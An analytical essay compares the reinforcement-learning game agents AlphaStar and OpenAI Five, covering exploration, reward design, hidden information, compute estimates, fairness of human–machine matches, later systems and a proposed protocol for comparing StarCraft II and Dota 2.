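Vinyals considered exploration the core problem in StarCraft. At the start of a game, the workers collect minerals automatically. A program that tries random actions will mostly pull them away, so "almost anything you can do in the early game is bad". To benefit from a second base, the program must choose a worker, send it to a suitable place, have it construct the right building, wait for that to finish and then send more workers there. Each step takes time or resources, and the benefit comes only after the last one.

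Suppose a program choosing at random gets each of the five steps right one time in a hundred. It will complete the sequence on average once in 10 billion (100⁵) attempts. If each step had its own reward, the program could learn the steps one at a time in about 500 attempts. The real probabilities are unknown, but the example shows why feedback along the way matters much more than the number of possible actions.

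Learning to use aircraft is also hard because the program may already have a strategy that wins more often than its first attempts with aircraft. Suppose it wins 50% of its games with ground units, 30% when it first tries aircraft and 60% once it can control them well. To reach 60%, it has to keep practising with aircraft even though it loses more often at first. Imitation lets it skip most of that early period.

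DeepMind tried training agents without imitation, and they learned to attack with all their workers. Random actions sometimes send a worker into the enemy base, and an opponent that is also a beginner has not learned to defend. The attack wins some games, so the agent repeats it with more workers. This strategy beats beginners but teaches the agent almost nothing about building an economy or an army.

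OpenAI Five also got stuck at times, with its heroes crowding into one lane and learning to stay away from Roshan. But it had much more feedback to learn from. Landing the final blow on a creep brought a total reward of about 0.4, including gold and experience. For enemy buildings, OpenAI gave two-thirds of the reward gradually as the building lost health, so a hero was rewarded for damaging a tower long before it could destroy one.

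Rewards are easier to find in Dota 2 partly because of the game itself. Creeps keep walking towards the heroes, so even a hero that wanders aimlessly will meet something it can fight. But OpenAI also chose what to reward, and DeepMind could have rewarded AlphaStar for every mineral it collected. A StarCraft player who collects minerals and never spends them will lose, however, so a designer would have to decide how much to reward workers, buildings and soldiers at each stage of the game. Irpan noted that such rewards are easier to learn from than wins and losses only if the designer chooses them well.

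OpenAI's rewards also had a drawback, because the program learned to collect rewards, which usually but not always meant learning to win. While investigating a failed surgery, a team member found that the program won about 55% of its games against the unchanged version when 128 of the network's parameters were set to zero. Berner and colleagues think training had missed this improvement because the change raised the win rate but left the total reward about the same.

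OpenAI also scripted item buying, the part of Dota 2 that most resembles StarCraft's hardest discoveries. A Dota 2 hero has to turn gold into useful items, much as a StarCraft program has to learn to turn minerals into buildings and buildings into an army. Item buying might have been easier to learn from scratch than a build order, but OpenAI Five didn't have to learn it.

### When only the result counts

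OpenAI ran an experiment that rewarded the system only for winning or losing, which gives some idea of how hard Dota 2 is without the other rewards. It set the time horizon to one hour so that the outcome of a game would count even at the start, and kept the other settings as in a normal run of that size.

The agent reached 155 on TrueSkill, a scale that estimates skill from match results. That is far above the hand-scripted bot (about 105) but far below the version of OpenAI Five that beat OG (254).

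DeepMind's StarCraft test without human data is the nearest equivalent to the Dota test. Both agents started from random play and learned only from the results of their games. The Dota agent consistently beat a bot that can defeat human beginners, while the StarCraft agent was rated below the weakest bot in the game. This is the best evidence in either project that StarCraft is harder to learn from scratch.

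This comparison rests on only one run for each game. The two agents trained with different algorithms and different amounts of practice, and their rating scales are unrelated. OpenAI's agent still relied on scripts to buy items, and its varied training games may have helped it discover things by chance. DeepMind's agent played an easier version of StarCraft, with one match-up on one map. The gap in results is wide enough that StarCraft is probably harder in this respect, but how much harder is unknown.

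### What the opponent hides

In Dota 2, both teams know all ten heroes before play begins. After that, a team mainly has to infer where the enemy heroes are and what they are about to do. When an enemy hero disappeared into the fog, OpenAI Five kept receiving the hero's last known details and the time since it had last seen the hero. It did not know how much gold the enemy heroes had, and it had to estimate whether Roshan was alive if nobody had checked.

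This information goes out of date within seconds, but a team often gets it back quickly because enemy heroes have to show themselves to collect gold or attack a tower. A wrong guess may get a hero killed, but the hero later returns and the game continues.

A StarCraft player has to infer what the opponent is building, which can stay hidden for minutes. According to Vinyals, a player forms a belief about the opponent's plan and sends a scout when that belief becomes too uncertain. If the scout finds no buildings in the opponent's base, the opponent has probably hidden them close to the player's own base for a surprise attack, and a player who does not respond may lose within minutes.

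Scouting also takes the scout away from other tasks and may reveal the player's own intentions. AlphaStar received no reward for guessing the opponent's plan correctly, so the only reason for it to learn to scout was that scouting helped it win.

A DeepMind test gives some evidence of how much hidden information interferes with learning. Against ten fixed opponents, an agent whose value function received information from both sides during training won 82% of its games, while one whose value function received only its own side's information won 22%. Neither agent's policy received the opponent's information, so the benefit came entirely from better feedback in training.

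OpenAI Five reached professional level without this help. That fits the idea that Dota 2 hides less of what matters, but OpenAI never tried the method, which might have sped up its training too. StarCraft players do have more to infer, and their mistakes do more damage. Yet AlphaStar Final reached Grandmaster level even though scouting was one of its weaker skills, so a program can play at a high level without scouting well.

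### The case for StarCraft II

Researchers' expectations before the matches do not show which game is harder. Irpan wrote in 2017 that Dota 2 filled a similar niche to StarCraft and that both needed new ideas. Vinyals says that when he started on the project, he did not think a neural network alone could play the full game of StarCraft, and he expected AlphaStar to lose 5–0 to TLO. OpenAI's researchers also misjudged how much new science Dota 2 would take.

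After AlphaStar Final reached Grandmaster, Fortune's *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game StarCraft 2* (2019) said that Dota 2 involves less long-term strategy than StarCraft but adds team coordination. It quoted Klein, a researcher outside the AlphaStar project, who said that earlier AI programs had usually dealt with one kind of problem, such as gathering information or modelling an opponent, whereas StarCraft requires a program to deal with all of them at once.

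Klein's description is accurate, but most of it also applies to Dota 2, whose players act under uncertainty, look for information and anticipate their opponents. OpenAI's horizon experiment is evidence against the claim about long-term strategy if that means looking many minutes ahead. The claim is reasonable if it means committing early to a hidden plan that may decide the game, and StarCraft's cycles of strategies give it a little more support.

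Vinyals's argument about exploration is much stronger. It explains why random play fails in StarCraft, and the results of training without human games support it. But it applies mainly to programs that start from nothing. AlphaStar learned from almost a million human games, so the hardest part of exploration was largely over before reinforcement learning began.

### The case for Dota 2

Berner and colleagues stress the length of Dota 2 games, and Fortune mentions the need for teamwork. The LessWrong post calls OpenAI's early results "way more surprising" than a program beating people at Go, partly because a Dota team has to choose its heroes, items and level of aggression to suit the enemy team. This reasoning overstates what OpenAI's program did, since scripts bought the items and a separate search later picked the heroes.

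Game length still adds some difficulty, because every training game takes a lot of time and compute, but a standard algorithm could manage the planning that long games require. Teamwork adds less, because in theory teams are hard mainly when their members have separate information, and OpenAI Five's heroes shared nearly all of theirs.

The better argument that Dota 2 is harder rests on the parts of the game OpenAI left out. AlphaStar Final learned all three StarCraft II races, including every unit and building. OpenAI Five never learned 100 of Dota 2's 117 heroes, or the items that let one hero control several units. A program that had to play every hero, choose its own items and cope with any draft would face a much larger task than the one OpenAI Five mastered, possibly one harder than StarCraft II. OpenAI's slow progress with 25 heroes gives some support to this possibility, but it does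 not show whether the full game needed a better method or just more training.

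## What would a fair comparison of progress require?

A fair comparison would train one method on both games, with the same budget and the same kind of human help, and nobody has done that. The published figures allow only a rough comparison of the computation used. On plausible assumptions, AlphaStar's league used about one to slightly over two times as much computation for learning as OpenAI Five.

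### Counting the computation

OpenAI measures computation in *petaflop/s-days*. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second for a day:

$$10^{15} \times 86{,}400 = 8.64 \times 10^{19} \text{ operations}$$

Berner and colleagues report that training OpenAI Five up to the OG match took 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days, or about 6.7 × 10²² operations, and that training Rerun took 150 ± 5 petaflop/s-days, or about 1.3 × 10²² operations. They estimated the operations in one training step on one graphics processor (GPU), then multiplied by the number of steps and GPUs.

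DeepMind reports hardware and time instead: twelve agents, each with 32 TPUs, for 44 days. Turning that into operations takes four steps.

1. The league used 12 × 32 × 44 = 16,896 TPU-days.
2. Each TPU here is a unit with eight cores and a peak speed of about 0.42 petaflop/s. Running at full speed throughout, they would have done about 7,100 petaflop/s-days of work.
3. Only half of them did any learning. According to Vinyals and colleagues, each agent had 16 units that ran the network to play games and a 128-core machine, equal to another 16 units, that updated its parameters. That leaves about 3,550.
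4. Real programs reach only part of the peak speed. People who make these estimates often assume a third, which gives about 1,170.

The last step is the weakest because DeepMind did not publish the share of peak speed it reached. The table shows how much the result depends on that share.

| Assumed share of peak speed | AlphaStar's learning (petaflop/s-days) | Multiple of OpenAI Five | Multiple of Rerun |
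|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 710 | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| 33% | 1,170 | 1.5 | 7.8 |
| 50% | 1,770 | 2.3 | 11.8 |

Leaving out step 3 would double all the AlphaStar figures. It would also make the comparison unfair, since OpenAI's totals exclude the GPUs used to play the games.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computation AI systems use, lists 1.1 × 10²³ operations for AlphaStar and 6.7 × 10²² for OpenAI Five, a ratio of about 1.6. Its figures for OpenAI Five and Rerun match OpenAI's totals for learning alone. The AlphaStar figure is consistent with either the learning TPUs running at 36% of peak speed or all the TPUs running at 18%. The ratio compares like with like only if the AlphaStar figure also covers learning alone.

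Such estimates can also change a great deal. Epoch AI's report *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) put DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Master above 10²³ operations. Epoch AI's later table gives it 3.4 × 10²⁰, at least 290 times lower. The 2024 report also listed no game-playing system above 10²³ after the AlphaGo programs, but AlphaStar is now estimated at just over that figure.

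OpenAI's own impression supports a small gap. Berner and colleagues name AlphaStar as one of two projects that "matched or slightly exceeded our scale".

### Which costs belong in the total?

The processors that did the learning were only part of the hardware each project used. Berner and colleagues estimate that they accounted for roughly 30% of the cost of OpenAI's training run. Another 30% went on GPUs that chose the heroes' actions, 30% on CPUs that ran the games, and 10% on everything else. DeepMind kept 16,000 StarCraft II matches running for each agent. It says the whole league needed about 50,000 CPU cores to do this, which a count of TPUs leaves out.

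The total computation also depends on how quickly the laboratory wanted results. OpenAI tested the effect of *batch size*, the amount of game experience that goes into each update. Rerun's batches were eight times as large as those in OpenAI's small experiments, so they needed about eight times as much hardware. In early training, the program reached a given skill only 2.5 times as fast with the larger batches, so it used about 8 / 2.5 = 3.2 times as much computation to get there. Berner and colleagues suspect that large batches help more later in training. Even so, a laboratory willing to wait longer could report a much lower total with the same method.

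A difference in total computation may also partly reflect engineering choices rather than the difficulty of the games. OpenAI found that training on each piece of experience two or three times, instead of once, could halve the speed of learning. DeepMind used each piece twice, with an algorithm that included corrections for older data.

A fair comparison must also specify which training run to count. OpenAI Five had used 820 petaflop/s-days of compute by the time OpenAI switched it off, while Rerun needed 150 to win over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. But Rerun relied on a design that OpenAI had worked out during the first run, so the smaller figure indicates how much compute another laboratory might need to repeat the work and leaves out the compute used to develop the design.

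Researchers usually count only the compute used in the final training run, a convention that surgery makes look especially arbitrary. If OpenAI had discarded its network after five months and started again, it would have used just as much compute over the ten months, but the total would have excluded the first five. Berner and colleagues advise caution about OpenAI Five's figure for this reason, but not about Rerun's.

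AlphaStar Final is more comparable to Rerun than to OpenAI Five, because DeepMind started its last league afresh after learning from earlier ones. AlphaStar took roughly five to twelve times as much compute as Rerun. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each race, and dividing the middle estimate by three gives 390 petaflop/s-days per race, or 2.6 times Rerun's total. Rerun's strength is also less certain than AlphaStar Final's, because OpenAI tested it against OpenAI Five and reports no matches between Rerun and people.

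Practice is another possible measure. Each AlphaStar learner processed about 50,000 decisions per second. If those decisions were as far apart as they were on Battle.net, 370 milliseconds on average, 44 days of training would cover:

$$50{,}000 \times 0.37 \times \frac{44}{365} \approx 2{,}200 \text{ years of play}$$

The figure falls to about 1,100 years if the 50,000 includes both uses of each piece of experience. Together, the twelve agents would have had 13,000 to 27,000 years of practice, compared with OpenAI Five's 45,000, so the gap is much smaller than a comparison with a single agent suggests.

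### The price of human help

These totals exclude the human games that AlphaStar learned from. At about ten minutes each, the 971,000 recordings contain roughly 18 years of StarCraft. That is far less than the practice each agent got later, but learning from them probably saved a lot of trial and error.

One way to measure how much the recordings helped would be to train the same system without them until it reached the same skill, then count the extra computation. DeepMind's test without human data was much too short to measure this.

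OpenAI's reward list and scripts need a price as well. Its small experiment with a reward only for winning doesn't provide one.

The two kinds of help would also not be equally easy to get for other games. StarCraft II has a large public archive of games because people have played it for years, but a new game would have none. Someone could write a reward list without an archive, but they would have to understand the game well to write a good one. Calling one system "less dependent on humans" than the other doesn't mean much without saying which kind of help is harder to get.

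### Seven kinds of fairness

In *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019), Canaan, Salge and colleagues divide the fairness of a match between a person and a program into seven dimensions. The paper discusses both projects but predates DeepMind's tests of AlphaStar Final. The table applies the seven dimensions to the final version of each system.

| Dimension | What it asks | OpenAI Five | AlphaStar Final |
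|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Do both sides receive the same information in the same form? | No, it received all visible data at once | Partly, it had a camera but received data instead of a picture |
| Output | Can both sides act in the same ways, at the same speed and precision? | No, it issued exact commands without a mouse | Partly, it had a speed limit but could select distant units freely |
| Experience | Have both sides practised equally? | No, it had 45,000 years | No, each agent had over 1,000 years by the estimate above |
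| Knowledge | Do both sides have the same information prepared by others? | No, it had scripts and a table for drafting | No, it had trained on a vast set of human games |
| Compute | Do both sides have the same computing power? | No clear way to compare with a brain | The same problem, though each agent could play on one consumer GPU |
| Psychological | Do nerves and tiredness affect both sides? | Only the humans | Only the humans |
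| Common sense | Do both sides know the same things about the world? | No, the humans knew far more | No, the humans knew far more |

Players and journalists focused on input and output. Canaan and colleagues cite a Motherboard article comparing OpenAI Five to a team with "programmable mice and telepathy", and point out that tournaments have disqualified people for using such mice.

They also observe that contests between people treat these dimensions differently. Organisers make rules about bodies and equipment, such as weight classes and bans on drugs, but usually treat practice, knowledge and calm nerves as part of a player's skill. People often call a match unfair when a machine is the better-prepared player, though nobody would say this of a person who had studied harder.

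Which dimensions matter therefore depends on the question. Input and output matter most for deciding whether a program beat its opponents through better decisions or just faster clicking. Experience, knowledge and compute matter more for comparing two learning methods. Nerves hardly matter in that comparison because neither program gets nervous.

Some researchers reject the complaint about speed. Canaan and colleagues cite Haomiao Huang, who argued that AlphaStar was right to exploit its precise control because the research was meant to solve real-world problems. That is a good defence of AlphaStar as engineering, but it doesn't show how good the program's strategy was.

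Canaan and colleagues argue that a completely fair match between a human and a machine is impossible. The human could be given help, such as extra boards for a chess player to work out moves, but with enough help the human would be using the same program as the machine, and the match would have no point. Forbidding the machine every technique that looks like mere calculation would also fail, because everything a computer does is calculation. They conclude that only a system essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human could compete on fully equal terms.

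This is a strong objection to using a game to prove that a machine has human-level intelligence, but a much weaker one to comparing AlphaStar with OpenAI Five, because two programs can have the same interface, practice and hardware even if no human can match them. Canaan and colleagues themselves say that imperfect benchmarks still have value, and that researchers often follow a first success by reducing its unfair advantages, as DeepMind did when it gave AlphaStar a camera.

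They also discuss a less demanding standard from robot soccer. Peter Stone and colleagues wanted rules that preserve the "essence of the game", so that people would agree the robots had won at soccer and not at something that only looked like it. By this standard, AlphaStar Final clearly played StarCraft II, but it is less clear whether OpenAI Five played Dota 2, because it played without 100 of the game's heroes.

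### Skill or general ability?

A fair comparison also has to say what kind of progress it measures. François Chollet, who created the Keras programming library, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a single task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can buy it with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new tasks. A post on LessWrong took a similar position in its title, *AlphaStar: Impressive for RL progress, not for AGI progress*. (RL is reinforcement learning, and AGI is *artificial general intelligence*, meaning a system that can handle most tasks people can.)

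Part of the disagreement comes from how people judge one another. Canaan and colleagues cite the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who warned that we infer competence from performance. We expect a person who plays Go brilliantly to cope with a different board size, but most game-playing programs cannot do so without more training. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five had similar limits. OG's players could have played one of the missing heroes passably, while OpenAI Five had never learned to use it. AlphaStar's Zerg network could not take the place of its Protoss network.

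One result from OpenAI's public event supports the sceptics more than the overall win rate does. Canaan and colleagues report that the team with ten wins got them in a row. Even a team with a 74% chance of winning each game would do so only about one time in twenty (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). This calculation somewhat overstates the case, because the team had the most extreme record among thousands, but the program was apparently losing most of its games to this team. One possible explanation is that the team had found a weakness it could exploit repeatedly.

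The sceptics' case has limits, though. Neither program could have won by memorising games, because human opponents keep producing positions that never came up in training, so both must have generalised to some extent. It is unclear how far they could go beyond what they had practised, and a match under familiar conditions provides little evidence about that.

A trained program can also be narrower than the method that produced it. OpenAI Five could play only Dota 2, but OpenAI trained it on Rapid, the same system it used to train a robot hand. Berner and colleagues expect their methods to work in any continuous contest between two teams in which one side's gain is the other's loss, as long as developers can run hundreds of thousands of copies of it in parallel, which is a demanding condition.

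Vinyals and colleagues suggest that similar methods could help with personal assistants, self-driving cars and robotics. Like StarCraft, these areas involve hidden information and require quick decisions. But they usually lack an exact simulator and a clear winner, so success in StarCraft is only modest evidence that the methods would work there.

Both sides could accept nearly all of these facts. They would see two narrow experts if they looked only at what the finished programs could do, but a large advance, probably similar in each project, if they compared what reinforcement learning could do in 2019 with what it could do in 2017.

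### What later systems needed

Later StarCraft II programs reached a high level with much less computation, which suggests that AlphaStar needed much of its computation because it came first. Tencent's TStarBot-X (2020), for example, could compete with expert players with far less computation than AlphaStar. Its developers found that a faithful copy of AlphaStar's method failed at that smaller scale, so they had to change the method.

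StarCraft Commander, or SCC, used about a tenth of AlphaStar's computation. Its developers report that it beat Grandmaster players in tests and top professionals at a live event. ROA-Star (2023) kept AlphaStar's league but gave the exploiters specific goals and trained its agents to model what the opponent was doing. Its developers report that it was stronger than AlphaStar and used far less computation.

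These later systems all kept AlphaStar's imitation learning and some form of its league, but not its enormous budget. They provide less evidence about whether StarCraft II can be learned from scratch, since all three started with human games.

For Dota, the most useful evidence comes from Tencent's Honor of Kings program, which used a pool of 40 heroes. Ye, Chen and colleagues first trained separate networks on fixed groups of heroes, then trained one network to imitate them all, and finally trained it further on random line-ups. The resulting network beat professional players. This approach avoids the mismatch between new and practised heroes that may have slowed OpenAI down.

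Honor of Kings has shorter games and a smaller map than Dota 2, so results from that game don't show that the same approach would have worked for OpenAI. But they make OpenAI Five's restricted hero pool look more like a limit of OpenAI's training schedule than of reinforcement learning.

### A general-purpose model and League of Legends

AlphaStar and OpenAI Five each trained for a single game. A more ambitious test would have a general-purpose model learn a game the way a person does. Elon Musk proposed something close to this on 25 November 2025, when he challenged the best human League of Legends team to a 2026 match against Grok 5, a general-purpose model from his company xAI. League of Legends is a five-a-side game much like Dota 2.

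Musk's conditions addressed several of the complaints about the earlier matches. According to VnExpress' *Elon Musk challenges top League of Legends team to face AI Grok*, Grok 5 would see the game only through a camera pointed at a monitor, and its reactions and clicking speed would stay within human limits. Musk also said that it could play any game "just by reading the instructions and experimenting".

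T1, the reigning world champions, accepted the challenge. A co-founder of Riot Games, which makes League of Legends, replied that he was willing to discuss it, but Sheep Esports reported that the date and the teams were still unclear. Financial News' *Faker, Let's Compete* (2025) reported that Grok 5 was expected in the first quarter of 2026. Grok 5 missed that date, and in September 2026 xAI's current model was still Grok 4.7. *Forget GTA 6 (ahem)* (Allan, 2026) describes that version making a simple game from a single prompt. The challenge has therefore produced no evidence yet about how well a general-purpose model plays at this level.

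Even if the match takes place, the announced conditions leave gaps. A limit on average clicking speed would still allow the bursts of fast clicking that caused the dispute over AlphaStar. Musk did not say how many practice games "experimenting" allows, and a model that practised for thousands of years would differ from OpenAI Five much less than the announcement suggests. A general-purpose model will also have been trained on a great deal of text about League of Legends strategy, so the game would not be new to it, although this is no more unfair than a person reading a guide.

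It also matters whether one copy of the model would control all five champions (League's heroes) or five copies would each see only their own screen. Using five copies would test teamwork between players with different information, which OpenAI Five's setup largely avoided.

The camera would make the test harder for reasons that have little to do with strategy. Canaan and colleagues warn that requiring human-like vision could hold up research on games until computer vision was solved, and that recognising pixels is not what makes expert play interesting. Computer vision has improved greatly since 2019, so this is less of an obstacle now. But an AI could still lose because it misread the screen, and organisers could check for that by running some games in which it receives the game data directly.

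### A protocol for comparing the two games

A better comparison of StarCraft II and Dota 2 would need the following.

1. Researchers use the same learning algorithm in both games, changing only the parts that read observations and issue actions. They give both programs the same budget and report learning, playing and simulation costs separately.
2. They run two versions for each game. One starts from random play and the other from the same number of hours of human games. Both receive a reward only for winning, and any further help goes into a separate test.
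3. They repeat every run at least three times, so that one lucky or unlucky run does not decide the result.
4. The programs learn the full games, including all heroes, items and races, and choose their own purchases and drafts.
5. Both programs use a camera, the same reaction delay, and a limit on short bursts as well as on average speed. In Dota 2, each hero's controller gets its own camera.
6. The researchers keep some maps, heroes and rule changes out of training. They measure how well each program plays with them at first, and how much practice it needs to recover.
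7. The same experts play a frozen version of each program many times, with access to recordings of their earlier games.

The sixth item addresses Chollet's question. Researchers could answer it with the measure of training speed that OpenAI used in its hero-pool experiment:

$$\text{speedup}(s) = \frac{\text{updates needed from scratch to reach skill } s}{\text{updates needed by the trained program to reach skill } s}$$

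If a new program needs 10,000 updates to reach level s with a held-out hero, and the trained program needs 500, the speedup is 20. A value near 1 would mean the trained program's earlier training had hardly helped. Researchers could calculate the same speedup for a new StarCraft map, or for a Zerg program learning Protoss.

The two laboratories have already done parts of this, as the table shows.

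| Requirement | StarCraft II | Dota 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Same algorithm and budget in both games | Not done | Not done |
| With and without human games | Done in a small test | No test with imitation |
| Reward only for winning | Tested briefly without human data | Tested at small scale, with scripts |
| Repeated full training run | Not reported | One repeat (Rerun), with some differences |
| Full game content | All races, but only four maps | 17 of 117 heroes and some scripts |
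| Human-like interface | Partly, with a camera and speed limit | Reaction delay only |
| Unseen conditions | An accidental test on other maps, without figures | New versions of the game, but with more training |
| Repeated play by the same experts | Not done | Public event, but no organised series with professionals |

The number of games matters as much as the conditions. If a program wins a share p of n games, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

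$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a program that wins 60% of its games, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points after 30 games and about 10 after 100. A series of 100 games would also show whether the experts were learning. A fall in the program's win rate from 80% in the first 50 games to 60% in the last 50 would be just large enough to distinguish from chance. Playing 100 games of Dota 2 would take a professional team about 75 hours.

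Even this protocol would not give the two games a common scale of skill, because reaching the top 1% of players may take more work in one game than in the other. Reporting the practice needed to reach several levels, such as the median player, the top 1% and a professional, would at least show whether the games' ranking by difficulty depends on the level chosen.

Computation is probably no longer the main obstacle. Training three times from each of two starting points in both games would take twelve runs. If each used as much computation for learning as Rerun, 150 petaflop/s-days, they would need 1,800 petaflop/s-days in total, or about 1.6 × 10²³ operations. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, released in July 2025, is about 3,200 times as much. Rahman and colleagues estimate that 10²³ operations cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more at late-2023 cloud prices. If learning were still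 30% of the total cost, the twelve runs might cost between half a million and five million dollars.

Learning the full version of Dota 2 would take more training than the restricted version Rerun played, and learning StarCraft II from scratch might take far more, so the actual cost could be many times higher. Researchers would also need the game companies' cooperation, and professionals willing to spend weeks looking for ways to beat the same program.
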